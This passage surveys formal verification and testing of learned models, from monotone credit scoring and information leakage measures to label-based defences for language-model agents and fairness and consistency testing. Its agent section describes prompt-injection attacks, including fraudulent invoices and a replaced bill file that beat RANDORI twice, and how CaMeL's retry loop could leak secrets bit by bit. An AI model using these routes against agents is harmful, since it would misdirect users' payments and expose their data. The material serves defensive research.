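The best-documented use of monotone models is in credit scoring. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (Tan, 2026) describes the usual pipeline. It summarises a borrower's history with quantities such as the average balance, the highest balance and the number of months over the limit, none of which can fall when a monthly balance rises. It then passes these summaries to gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees and are constrained to keep the score monotone in each summary. The whole pipeline is therefore monotone in every monthly balance. The paper also reports that credit companies have patented and deployed recurrent neural networks with constrained weights. Outside finance, *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (Tan, 2026) reports that lattice networks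 run in production ranking systems.

It is less clear than Wurm suggests that regulators require monotonicity. Tan's first paper describes US supervisory guidance as making monotonicity a governance requirement. The second says that the guidance calls for sound and explainable models, and that strict monotonicity in every input is a choice and "not a regulatory mandate". The second account is more careful, and it means that a lender that requires monotonicity has to justify it on its merits.

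Tan's own model shows how monotonicity can hold over time. It keeps a fading total eₜ = αeₜ₋₁ + xₜ of the monthly balances xₜ, with α between 0 and 1, and the highest balance so far, mₜ = max(mₜ₋₁, xₜ). The score rises with both, and raising any month's balance can never lower either one. With α = 0.5, for example, balances of 2, 4 and 0 give a final total of 2.5 and a maximum of 4. Raising the first balance to 3 increases the total to 2.75 and leaves the maximum at 4. The full version first passes each balance through a learned increasing function.

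In tests on artificial data, the constraint lowered AUC by less than 0.0017. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter.) The benefit of learning such features, instead of having analysts design them, depended on what else the lender allowed, and was zero when the final model could also use a large set of unconstrained features.

Inputs outside the requirement can still affect the score in any way. Tan let national economic data change α and other model settings, which preserves the guarantee because any two borrowers being compared face the same economy. On Freddie Mac mortgages, this raised AUC by 0.006 to 0.013 when the model was trained on boom years and tested on the financial crisis.

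### When the requirement is wrong

A strict rule also excludes useful information. Suppose one borrower owes $1,000, $5,000 and $9,000 in successive months and another owes $9,000 in all three. The second owes at least as much every month, so a monotone model must rate that borrower as at least as risky, even if the lender sees rapidly growing debt as a warning sign. Tan lists trends, volatility and the time since the last missed payment among the informative quantities that the rule keeps out of the score.

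Holding the other inputs fixed can also change what a requirement means. In the loan-default data that Liu and colleagues used, risk must not rise with annual income, and the debt-to-income ratio is a separate input. If income doubles while that ratio stays fixed, debt doubles too. The requirement therefore means that someone with twice the income and twice the debt must never be rated the riskier borrower, which isn't obviously right.

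Sivaraman and colleagues warn that their method lets people impose monotonicity on features that should not have it. One of their own examples is questionable, because they require the predicted risk of heart disease to rise with resting blood pressure, although very low blood pressure can also be a sign of a failing heart. Accuracy on their test data did not suffer, but a small group of unusual patients has little effect on average accuracy. If the risk does increase at both ends of the range, a monotone network cannot learn that, however many patients with very low blood pressure are in its training data.

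## Noninterference in networks and in the systems around them

A lender can keep its network from using a protected attribute by leaving it out of the input, and the same method protects any other secret the system doesn't need. But some systems need the sensitive or untrusted input. A password checker has to read the password, and even a good one reveals whether a guess was right, as Teuber and Beckert point out in *An Information-Flow Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (2023). An assistant that pays bills has to read invoices from strangers, some of which may be fraudulent. In these cases, the practical question is how much the secret or the stranger can influence the output.

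### Small weights on a secret

A trained network that receives a secret almost always violates exact noninterference, which requires that the secret never change the public output. Training adjusts the weights on the secret, and their effects cancel exactly only by coincidence. For example, a network might compute the score x + 0.000001s, where x is an income between 0 and 1 and s is a secret bit. Hardly any decision based on this score depends on s, but the scores for s = 0 and s = 1 differ at every income, so a verifier checking exact noninterference will reject the network.

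One replacement is a bound on how far the secret can move the output. Difference-tracking verifiers can prove such a bound, which for this score is a millionth. But someone who knows the formula and the income can still read s off the sixth decimal place. If the lender publishes only two decimals, s changes the published score only when the score is within a millionth of a rounding boundary, which is true of about one income in 10,000. How much an observer learns therefore depends on both the size of the change and the precision of the published output.

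Wurm expects most violations in trained networks to be too small to matter, but gives no measurements. Existing measurements show much larger effects, at least for attributes that help predict the outcome.

### Measuring leakage in bits

A bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Suppose an observer of the lending model knows an applicant's income and sees the decision, and the two values of s are equally common. The decision reveals s for incomes from 0.5 up to two thirds, so the observer learns one bit in that range and nothing at other incomes. If incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average leak is one sixth of a bit and the maximum is one bit.

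Teuber and Beckert measure the observer's chance of guessing the secret in one try. With three equally likely passwords, this chance starts at 1/3. After one login attempt, the observer either knows the password (probability 1/3) or has two candidates left, so the chance rises to 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. In the lending model, the chance of guessing s rises from 1/2 to 7/12.

These measures can differ so much that a leakage figure means little without the name of the measure. *NIFuzz* (2025) gives an example of a short program from which an observer can learn at most 2 bits in one run and 0.5 bits on average. The average falls to about 0.0013 bits for an observer who ignores the public input.

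In *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications*, Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) counted how many inputs a secret affects. Their tool, NPAQ, handles binarized networks, in which every weight is 1 or −1. It translates two linked copies of a network into a logical formula whose solutions are the inputs to count. Exact counting is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any formula in propositional logic, so NPAQ estimates the number. It randomly divides the possible solutions into small groups, counts the actual solutions in one group and multiplies by the number of groups.

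Baluta and colleagues trained four networks to predict income from census data with 66 yes-or-no inputs, then changed gender, race and marital status one at a time. The prediction changed for 11% to 28% of all possible inputs, and 19% on average. If the two values of the attribute are equally likely, the prediction leaks an average of 0.19 bits about the attribute to someone who knows the other inputs.

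NPAQ guarantees only that each count is within a factor of 1.8 of the true value, with a probability of at least 80%. The actual errors seem to be smaller, since its separate estimates of how often the prediction rises, falls and stays the same always add up to between 98% and 103%.

Binarized networks may exaggerate the problem, though, because a weight of 1 or −1 can't shrink towards 0 when an input is unimportant. For ordinary networks trained on the same dataset, Ma and colleagues found that gender changed the decision for only 0.7% of random inputs.

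*Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* (Monjezi, Tan and colleagues, 2023) presents DICE, a tool that searches for the people whose scores depend most on their protected attributes. DICE runs a network on every combination of protected values for one person and groups scores that lie within 0.025 of one another. If there are k groups and all combinations are equally likely, seeing the score multiplies the chance of guessing the combination by k, a leak of log₂ k bits. A second measure, the average number of bits leaked, also depends on the sizes of the groups. For 16 combinations, four groups of four leak 2 bits by both measures. Five groups of 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1 leak 2.3 bits by the guessing measure and 1.9 by the average one, so which person's case is worse depends on the measure.

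On the census data, which has 90 combinations of sex, race and age, DICE found at most about 36 groups for one person in an hour. Monjezi and colleagues report a leak of 4.05 bits out of a possible 5.3. This is presumably an average over many test cases, since 36 groups amount to 5.2 bits by their own formula. The maximum is 5.3 bits because the tolerance allows at most 40 groups, while the 90 combinations themselves carry 6.5 bits. The leak is far from tiny, though some of it may just be the ordinary effect of age on income.

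DICE searches for leaks but doesn't prove an upper limit on them, so another person's score could leak more than any it found. The developers switched single neurons on or off to reduce the leak. On the census network, this cut the leak by about 20% and lowered accuracy by 3%.

### Labels around a language model

When a language model reads someone's inbox and acts on it, researchers assume that its reply may depend on anything in its input, and they try to prove noninterference for the program around the model. They do this because counting and difference bounds help little with such a model. It is far larger than the networks these tools can handle, and the user wants its output to depend on what it reads.

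An agent is a language model with a program that lets it use tools, for example to send email. The main threat is prompt injection, in which text that the agent should only read, such as a web page, contains instructions that the model then follows. An attack can also work without instructions. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an invoice with the attacker's account number, where the agent may carry out exactly the steps the user wanted but pay the attacker.

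Information-flow control attaches a label to every value. In the simplest scheme, a label is a set that may contain U for untrusted and S for secret. A stranger's email has the label {U}, and the user's bank balance has the label {S}. A value computed from several others gets the join of their labels, which in this scheme is the union, so a summary of the email and the balance has the label {U, S}. Tools check labels before they act. A payment tool can block a payment if the recipient's label contains U, and an email tool can block a message to an outsider if the text's label contains S.

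The first check protects integrity, meaning that untrusted data doesn't control trusted actions, and the second protects confidentiality. Both are forms of noninterference.

A model's reply may depend on everything in its conversation, so the reply gets the join of the labels on all of that content. A single email from a stranger therefore makes every later reply untrusted, and a payment tool that accepts only trusted input will reject them all.

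### A branch not taken

Following data from one variable to the next is not enough, because a program can also reveal a secret through the steps it skips. Fenton published the classic example in 1974. A version for an agent looks like this:

```
rich = True
low = True
if balance > 10000: low = False
if low: rich = False
if rich: send_email(stranger, "rich!")
```

Suppose the monitor labels a variable S whenever the program assigns to it under a secret condition. With a balance of 20,000, the third line sets `low` to False, and the monitor labels it S. The program then skips the assignment on the fourth line, so `rich` stays True and unlabeled, and the monitor allows the email. With a balance of 5,000, the program skips the assignment on the third line, sets `rich` to False and sends nothing. The stranger therefore learns whether the balance is above 10,000. The monitor doesn't detect this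 leak because it checks only one run at a time, and the leak is a difference between two runs.

A standard remedy is for the monitor to stop the program when it is about to change an unlabelled variable under a secret condition. Here the monitor would stop the first run at the third line, before any email goes out. The second run would finish, so someone who can see whether a run finished would still learn one bit about the secret. Most security guarantees of this kind permit this leak.

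### FIDES and CaMeL

Two agent designs from 2025, FIDES and CaMeL, combine labels with the dual-LLM pattern. One model plans and chooses the tool calls but never reads untrusted data directly. A second, quarantined model reads that data and can only return values.

Girrens and Wang describe how FIDES and CaMeL differ. FIDES keeps a confidentiality label and an integrity label for everything the planning model has read, and checks each tool call against these labels and those of the call's arguments. In CaMeL, the planning model turns the user's request into code. An interpreter runs the code and records where each value came from and who may receive it, and each tool has its own policy about which values it accepts. These policies can express more than a simple label can, but the system's safety depends on how carefully each policy is written.

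In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found gaps in both. CaMeL's interpreter has the flaw in the example above, because it changes a variable's label only on the branch the code takes. CaMeL also runs the interpreter inside an ordinary Python loop that retries after a failure and doesn't track labels. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can leak a bit. One bit might be tolerable, but a program can use the loop to leak the whole secret bit by bit.

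FIDES has a noninterference theorem, but only for one fixed agent loop. By design, its confidentiality guarantee does not cover secrets that spread through a program's choice of branch. FIDES also has an optional exception for values drawn from a small set, such as yes or no, because they can carry little information. CaMeL has no comparable theorem.

### Isolated conversations in LLMbda

Garby and colleagues propose LLMbda, a small programming language in which any program satisfies noninterference, including programs that a language model writes while the agent is running. It adds operations on conversations to the lambda calculus, a minimal language whose programs consist only of functions. Sending a prompt adds it to the current conversation. *Fork* runs part of a program on a temporary copy of the conversation and then restores the original. *Clear* starts an empty conversation.

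With these operations, quarantine takes one line of code. The program forks the conversation, clears the copy, asks the model there to extract something from a stranger's email, such as a date, and returns the answer, so the main conversation never contains the email. The answer still has the label {U}, but the program can pass it around without making later replies untrusted, as long as it doesn't put the answer into the main conversation.

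A conversation's label is the join of the labels of everything sent to it. If the model replies with code, the interpreter runs that code under the conversation's label, so everything the code computes gets at least that label. An attacker may persuade the model to write any program, but the program's results will still be untrusted.

The rule about branches also applies to conversations. In an example from Garby and colleagues, a program sends the model a message to remember that x is false, then sends a second message to set x to true only if a secret bit is 1. The interpreter stops the program at the second message, because the presence or absence of that message in a public conversation would reveal the secret bit.

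### What the theorem promises

Language models choose their replies at random, so a guarantee about them has to compare probabilities. If every run finishes, it is simple to state: changing the secret must not change the probability of any public output. Runs that never finish, or that the monitor stops, complicate this. Suppose a program produces public output A or B with these probabilities:

| | Output A | Output B | No result |
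|---|---|---|---|
| Secret is 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Secret is 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Termination-insensitive noninterference should allow this difference if more runs finishing could make the two rows equal. Here it could, since raising both rows to 0.5 for A and 0.5 for B uses up exactly the missing probability. In general, write μ₀ and μ₁ for the two rows of output probabilities. Garby and colleagues require a third row ω such that

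μ₀ ≤ ω and μ₁ ≤ ω for every output, and the entries of ω add up to at most 1.

If the second row were 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, ω would need at least 0.5 for A and 0.8 for B, which adds up to 1.3, so the program would violate the property. Garby and colleagues first tried a more obvious definition, which compares the probabilities among the runs that finish, and found it incorrect. It would reject the table above because A makes up 62.5% of the finished runs in one row and 44% in the other.

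Half the sum of the differences between the two rows cannot exceed the average probability of no result. Both quantities are 0.15 in the table. If a program always finishes, the probability of no result is zero, so the rows must be identical.

The proof defines ω as the output probabilities under a second set of rules for running programs. These rules skip any computation as soon as its label is too high for the observer and return an empty value instead. Skipping can only make more runs finish, so these probabilities are at least as large as the original ones. They are also the same for both secrets, because the secret computations never run.

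The theorem leaves several things out:

- A program that finishes only when the secret is 0 satisfies it, and anyone who can tell that the program has stopped learns the secret. A loop around the whole program could repeat this leak, so the loop has to be part of the LLMbda program.
- It assumes that a reply depends only on chance and the current conversation. A model service that remembered other conversations could carry data between them.
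- It treats all data sources as part of the program, and relies on the developer to label them correctly and to put the right checks in each tool.

The proofs are written in Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs. Lean runs the interpreter too, so the theorems are about the program that calls the model rather than a simplified description of it. To connect this program to the theory, Garby and colleagues imagine drawing all of the model's possible replies at random in advance and running the interpreter on them. They prove that the results have exactly the probabilities that the theory assigns. The proof does not cover the code that sends requests over the network, which it treats as an unknown source of replies.

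### Two successes in 1,296 attacks

Garby and colleagues wrote an agent called RANDORI in LLMbda. Its design follows from the ban on untracked retries. The planning model first tests its code on invented data, where payments do nothing and every tool response is trustworthy, and it can correct the code as often as necessary. It then writes a final plan, which runs once on the real data, so error messages from that run never reach the model.

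They tested RANDORI on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection. They ran every combination of the 16 tasks and 9 attacks three times on each of three models. The table includes their reruns of CaMeL, some of which did not finish. "Endorsement" means that the plan may mark chosen pieces of untrusted data as trusted.

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacks resisted |
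|---|---|---|---|
| RANDORI | GPT-5.2 | 75% | 430 of 432 |
| RANDORI | Qwen3.7-plus | 75% | 432 of 432 |
| RANDORI | MiMo-v2.5 | 65% | 432 of 432 |
| RANDORI, no endorsement | Qwen3.7-plus | 63% | 432 of 432 |
| RANDORI, no endorsement | MiMo-v2.5 | 54% | 432 of 432 |
| CaMeL, no policy checks | GPT-5.2 | 67% | 239 of 240 |
| CaMeL, no policy checks | MiMo-v2.5 | 71% | 378 of 382 |
| CaMeL, with policy checks | GPT-5.2 | 38% | 231 of 231 |
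| CaMeL, with policy checks | MiMo-v2.5 | 38% | 357 of 357 |

With endorsement, RANDORI resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without its policy checks. CaMeL with its checks completed about half as many. Each completion rate is based on only 16 tasks, so its margin of error is roughly 20 to 25 percentage points.

The security figures are weaker evidence for the value of labels than they seem. In two thirds of the combinations, the attack needs a tool that the plan would never use, so separating planning from reading defeats it without any labels. CaMeL resisted about 99% of attacks even with its checks off. On GPT-5.2 it resisted every attack in the remaining third of combinations, where RANDORI failed twice. Because this benchmark barely distinguishes a provably secure agent from one that relies on separation alone, the case for LLMbda depends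 on the theorem.

The comparison of completion rates isn't quite fair to CaMeL either, because RANDORI's tools enforce less strict policies. For example, its tool for immediate payments requires a trusted recipient, but the listed policy for scheduled payments requires only a trusted amount. Although the theorem guarantees that the interpreter enforces this policy, an attacker could still supply the account number for a scheduled payment without breaking any rule.

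Strict checks also make other agents complete fewer tasks. Girrens and Wang's agent checks a complete plan before any tool runs. Turning on the label checks cut its success on AgentDojo tasks from 53% to 29%, mostly because the checks rejected plans that passed outside data to a sensitive tool, as a plan must do to pay the amount on an invoice.

### Endorsing and releasing information

In both successful attacks on RANDORI, the user asked the agent to pay a bill by following instructions in a text file whose contents the attacker had replaced. The agent can't do this task unless it treats part of an untrusted file as trusted. Endorsement deliberately weakens noninterference by allowing untrusted data to be relabeled as trusted, and declassification, its counterpart for secrets, does so by allowing secret data to be released.

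Garby and colleagues prove that endorsement in LLMbda doesn't weaken the protection of secrets, whatever untrusted data the attacker chooses and whatever the program endorses. An endorsement also has no effect in code that runs because of untrusted data, so an attacker can't simply inject one. But the theorem doesn't guarantee the integrity of the endorsed data itself.

A program can limit that risk by endorsing only values from a short list. Suppose the quarantined model sorts a stranger's email into one of eight categories, and the agent uses the category as the subject of its reply. The stranger can influence which category appears, which conveys at most 3 bits, but can't put other words in the subject line. The program has to endorse a copy of the untrusted value first, then keep the copy only if it is on the list. If the program tested the value before endorsing it, the test would make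 the rest of that branch untrusted, and an endorsement there would have no effect. Garby and colleagues have not yet formally proved that this method limits the risk.

A short list doesn't help with account numbers, because they can be almost anything. When a user says "pay the bill in this file", the user's decision to rely on the file justifies the endorsement, and no label can show whether that decision was wise.

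*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes labels that record how much information a value carries about its sources, which would add the leakage measures for networks to label tracking. Other 2026 designs require approval from a person or another authority, and differ in how long an approval lasts. In *PerMIT* (2026), untrusted data can reach a sensitive tool only after the user confirms it, but the confirmation stays valid for that value and tool as long as the system keeps its copy. PerMIT therefore guarantees noninterference except for what the system has already released. *APPA* (2026) limits an approval to a single tool call. *Agent libOS* (2026) ties it to one recipient and one exact message, but does not establish noninterference.

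*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) uses a separate language model to decide whether an output can be released. This model sees the protected records and the proposed output, and is supposed to answer "safe" only if the two are unrelated. The confidentiality guarantee is therefore no stronger than the model's judgement. *Agent libOS* uses such judgements more cautiously, as grounds to block a release or refer it to someone, but never to permit one.

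### Specifying what reclassification may do

Noninterference no longer describes a system that may endorse and declassify information, so another criterion is needed to specify which exceptions are acceptable. Kanniwadi and Myers (2026) examine three candidates in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*.

Robust declassification requires that an attacker who interferes learn no more than one who only watches. The instruction p = u × s violates it if p is public, s is secret and the attacker controls u. When u is 0, the attacker sees only 0, but the attacker can learn s by setting u to 1.

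Transparent endorsement requires that whoever supplies a value be able to read everything that went into it. Suppose Alice and Bob submit sealed bids, and the program gives both bids the same label, which is so secret that neither bidder can read either bid. Because the labels match, Bob can set his bid to Alice's bid plus 1 without breaking any flow rule. When the auctioneer endorses Bob's bid, Bob wins by the smallest possible margin without seeing Alice's. If the labels were less secret, so that each bidder could read their own bid, the flow rules would forbid the copying.

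Nonmalleable information flow combines the two requirements. Its original definition compares four runs at a time. It also depends on records of each endorsement and declassification inside the program, so one program can satisfy the definition while another that behaves identically from outside violates it.

Kanniwadi and Myers replace this with a comparison of attackers. The real attacker may change untrusted data in any way, even in response to secrets they can't read, while the ideal attacker can't respond to those secrets. A program is secure if, for every real attacker, some ideal attacker produces the same behaviour. In the flawed auction, the real Bob bids 41 when Alice bids 40 and 71 when she bids 70. An ideal Bob has to choose his bid without knowing hers, so he can't match both results, and the program fails the test.

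Garby and colleagues also prove that, under suitable typing rules, no attacker is more powerful than one who can interact with the program only where it endorses or declassifies. This justifies the common practice of auditing only those places. The proofs are machine-checked, but they cover only a simple imperative language without calls to a language model. Garby and colleagues still lack a precise definition of robust endorsement for programs that make random choices. They block chains of endorsements by marking each endorsed value and refusing to endorse it again, but have not formally characterised what this rule guarantees.

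## Searching for violating pairs and monitoring in use

Verification is difficult even for networks of a few thousand neurons, while many deployed models have millions or billions of parameters. Outsiders often can't see the weights, but they can still run the model and look for violating pairs. This search can disprove the property with a single pair but can't prove it, however many tests the model passes.

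### Sampling people at random

*Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) introduced Themis, an early tool that generates such tests automatically. Themis generates a random profile of a person and runs the software on every version of it that differs only in a protected attribute. If any decision differs, it counts the person as treated unfairly. The test doesn't require knowing the correct decision, such as who deserves a loan, because a difference between the decisions is itself a fault.

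If a share p of the first r people were treated unfairly, the margin of error is

z√(p(1 − p)/r),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Themis stops when this margin is small enough. In the lending model, s changes the decision at one sixth of all incomes, so a test of 1,000 random incomes would give about 16.7%, plus or minus 2.3 points.

The formula fails when Themis finds no violations, because p and the margin are then both 0 and Themis stops as soon as it has run its minimum number of tests. But if the model treated 0.3% of possible people unfairly, 1,000 random tests would still miss all of them about 5% of the time. In a domain as large as German Credit's, 0.3% is more than a trillion possible people.

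Galhotra and colleagues tested 20 programs that predict income or creditworthiness, 12 of which researchers had designed to avoid discrimination. One of these, a decision tree trained to be fair to men and women, gave them favourable predictions at rates only 0.5 percentage points apart. Yet changing a person's gender changed the prediction for 11.3% of inputs. Some of these differences favoured men and others favoured women, so most of the unfairness did not show up in the group rates. Changing a person's race changed the prediction for 38.4% of inputs.

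(These figures are rough. When all inputs are equally likely, the gap between group rates can't exceed the share of changed predictions, but for one regression model the two measured figures are 8.9% and 7.2%. Sampling error is the likely cause.)

### Following the slopes to a violating pair

Random sampling wastes most of its tests when violations are rare. The survey *Fairness Testing* (2022) describes later tools that address this by searching in two phases. They first look for violations across the whole domain, then search around each one, assuming that others are nearby. Aequitas introduced this scheme, but its first phase still samples at random.

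ADF, from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling*, uses the network's slopes to guide both phases:

1. Pick a person x from the dataset.
2. Run the network on every version of x with a different protected attribute. If any decision differs, save x and go to step 6.
3. Otherwise, choose the version x′ whose score differs most from that of x.
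4. For x and x′, compute how each unprotected attribute affects the loss, which measures how badly the network predicts the correct label. Where both slopes have the same sign, move that attribute one step in the direction that raises the loss, in both versions. Keep every attribute within its allowed range.
5. Return to step 2, and give up after ten rounds.
6. Try 1,000 small changes around each saved person. Each moves one attribute by one step, usually an attribute that has little effect on either score, so that the two decisions are likely to stay different. Save every new violation.

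Suppose ADF starts from an applicant to the lending model who has an income of 0.9 and deserves a loan. The scores are 1.8 for s = 0 and 1.7 for s = 1, both above the threshold of 1, so both versions of the applicant get a loan. Both scores rise with income, so ADF lowers the income in steps of 0.1. The scores become 1.6 and 1.4, then 1.4 and 1.1, then 1.2 and 0.8. The third step produces a violating pair because the threshold now lies between the two scores. In the second phase, one more step down gives another violating pair, with scores of 1 and 0.5.

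The table shows how many starting points led to a violation in the first phase. Symbolic generation, an older method, approximates the network with a decision tree and solves for inputs that follow each branch.

| Dataset and attribute | Starting points | Aequitas | Symbolic generation | ADF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, age | 1,000 | 101 | 291 | 658 |
| Census, race | 1,000 | 95 | 139 | 456 |
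| Census, gender | 1,000 | 37 | 54 | 334 |
| Bank, age | 1,000 | 43 | 142 | 872 |
| German Credit, age | 600 | 175 | 247 | 594 |
| German Credit, gender | 600 | 47 | 87 | 451 |

Over both phases, an average of 41% of the distinct inputs ADF generated were violations, compared with 18% for Aequitas. When each had 500 seconds, symbolic generation came close to ADF's success rate, but ADF found about 6.5 times as many violations.

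These rates measure how well a search finds violations, so they don't measure how unfair a network is. For gender in the census data, 18% of ADF's inputs were violations, compared with under 1% of the random inputs in Ma and colleagues' tests. ADF searches where violations are common, and its second phase can produce hundreds of near-copies of one person. To estimate how many people are affected, an auditor should sample at random, as Themis does. ADF's output is more useful for repairing a network. Retraining on the violations it found reduced discrimination by an average of 57% on data of this kind.

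### Faster searches and more realistic people

In *Efficient White-Box Fairness Testing through Gradient Search*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhang sped up ADF by reusing gradients from earlier steps. Their tool, EIDIG, found 19% more violations than ADF and ran more than twice as fast.

Both tools need access to the network's weights. *MAFT* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) removed this requirement by estimating each slope from two runs. It raises one attribute by a small amount h and divides the change in the score by h. For example, with h = 0.001, the estimated slope of x² at x = 2 is 4.001, and the true slope is 4. MAFT found about 6% more violations than EIDIG and was 16% slower. It still needs the model's scores, because an applicant who sees only "approved" or "refused" would nearly always measure a slope of 0.

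Du and Chen (2025), in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*, add causal information to existing search tools. They estimate which unprotected attribute the protected one influences most, and let the two people in a pair differ in both attributes. This improved the search in 93% of 1,296 test cases, finding up to 420 additional violations. Some of the gain may come from the looser definition of a violation, because a pair that differs in both age and marital status, for example, doesn't violate exact individual fairness.

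Like verifiers, these searches often produce people who could not exist. ADF keeps each attribute within its range but doesn't check whether the combination makes sense. In Zhang and colleagues' census example, it treats country codes as numbers and turns a missing country of origin into country 39. *Latent Imitator* (2023) instead searches a compressed representation of the data to try to generate more realistic people. An unrealistic pair still refutes a property that covers all inputs, but it is weak evidence that the model has harmed anyone.

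None of these tools can show that a region contains no violations. That takes a verifier, such as the one Xie, Zhang and colleagues present in *DeepGemini*.

### Two answers that can't both be right

Pairs can also expose errors when nobody knows the right answer. Suppose that before a tournament, a model gives a football team a 50% chance of winning it but a 40% chance of surviving the group stage. A team can't win without surviving the group stage, so at least one forecast must be wrong. Software testers use the term metamorphic testing for checking a relation between several outputs when they can't check each one alone.

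Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed consistency checks for models that outperform the people judging them. Their rules have the same "if R, then S" form as the fairness formulas, but they are chosen because the true answers must satisfy them. A violation therefore proves that at least one answer is wrong, although it doesn't show which.

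Chess engines are a good test because they play far better than any human. Leela Chess Zero rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Fluri and colleagues changed positions in ways that should leave the rating the same and counted how often it moved:

| Change | Positions | Moved by over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or mirror a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
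| Play the engine's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large errors are rare, occurring in 180 of the 200,000 positions (0.09%). In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because the move allowed checkmate.

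Letting the engine search eight times as many positions reduced the failures only by a factor of 3 to 7. Fluri and colleagues also replaced random sampling of boards with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies the boards that cause the largest disagreements. It found up to nine times as many disagreements above 0.75 as random sampling did, but fewer small ones.

### Forecasts, human rights and bail

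Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to forecast future events, using 380 questions in 1,220 versions. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong above 0.2:

| Rule | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
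| Running totals never fall, and record times never rise | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Fluri and colleagues take the last row as a sign that complex checks may keep working as models improve, but its scores aren't comparable with those in the other rows. Under Bayes' rule, P(A | B)P(B) equals P(B | A)P(A), and the score is the square root of the difference between the two products. Products of 0.30 and 0.35 therefore count as a strong violation, whereas the probabilities of an event and its opposite do so only if their sum differs from 100% by more than 20 points. Some of GPT-4's apparent weakness on Bayes' rule comes from this scoring method.

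Fluri and colleagues asked exactly the same question four times and found that random variation in the answers accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations. When they told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong violations of the first rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations of the rewording rule rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Training a model to pass one check may therefore not help it pass the others.

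The legal tests had mixed results. Fluri and colleagues tested a model that predicts human-rights violations from the facts of a case. Its predictions rarely changed when they reworded a random fact, but half of its "no violation" predictions flipped when they reworded the fact that the model weighted most heavily. For bail, they gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 suspects, each with ten altered versions that were clearly better or worse. For 78 suspects (5%), the model refused bail but granted it to a version with a worse record, which violates monotonicity. The rate per pair is lower than 5% because each suspect appeared in several pairs.

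### Betting against a forecaster

Scores on such different scales are hard to combine. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures every inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against it. The paper treats forecasts as prices in a market. If the event happens, the market pays the logarithm of the ratio of the new price to the old. If it doesn't, the same formula applies with each price subtracted from one.

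Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its opposite 0.6. The trader moves the prices to p and 1 − p. If the event happens, the profit is log(p/0.5) + log(p/0.4), and otherwise it is log((1 − p)/0.5) + log((1 − p)/0.6). The two are equal at p ≈ 0.45, where the trader earns about 0.01 either way. Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also have a sum that is off by 0.1, but they guarantee a profit of 0.057, because the same error yields more profit when a forecast is close to 0 or 1.

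Paleka and colleagues tested models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 with ten consistency rules, mostly on 5,000 groups of related questions per forecaster. More consistent forecasters were also more accurate. The correlation was above 0.9 for some rules about conditional probability, but weak for other rules. Consistency checks can therefore give some indication of a forecaster's quality years before the events happen. The researchers also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028.

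Despite this correlation, making a forecaster more consistent may not make it more accurate. One such forecaster answers related questions as well and adjusts its answers to remove the trader's profit. It became more consistent on the rules it was optimised for, but not on other rules, and its forecasts were no more accurate.

A model can be perfectly consistent and still wrong, so passing consistency checks is a poor reason to trust it more. A forecaster that is certain of one false story about the future and derives every answer from it satisfies all ten rules. A chess engine that rates every position as a draw passes all four chess checks. The checks are more useful for finding failures, which can give us reason to trust a model less.

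### Changing one detail in a prompt

Testers look for bias in language models in the same way, by changing a detail such as a name or an ethnicity in a prompt and comparing the answers. Zhang and colleagues tried this with ADF on small networks that label online comments as toxic. They took 1,000 Wikipedia comments that mentioned an ethnic group and replaced it with a different one. One network changed its label for 117 of the comments, and another network trained on the same comments changed its label for 52.

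Choosing the prompts is the hard part of testing a general-purpose model. *GenFair* (2025) argues that metamorphic testing finds few fairness faults unless the original prompts are good. Prompts built from templates are less varied than random ones and miss biases that appear only in contexts the templates' designers left out. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) presents CAFFE, which builds its tests around what the user is trying to do. It detects up to 60% more violations than earlier metamorphic tests, especially where the bias depends on the purpose of the prompt. The 60% figure is a best case and compares testing methods, so it doesn't measure how biased current models are.

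Language models usually sample their answers at random, so a tester has to compare two distributions of answers statistically. If a model recommends one applicant 80% of the time and an otherwise identical one 75% of the time, the tester needs about 1,100 answers for each applicant to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

### Comparing each decision with earlier ones

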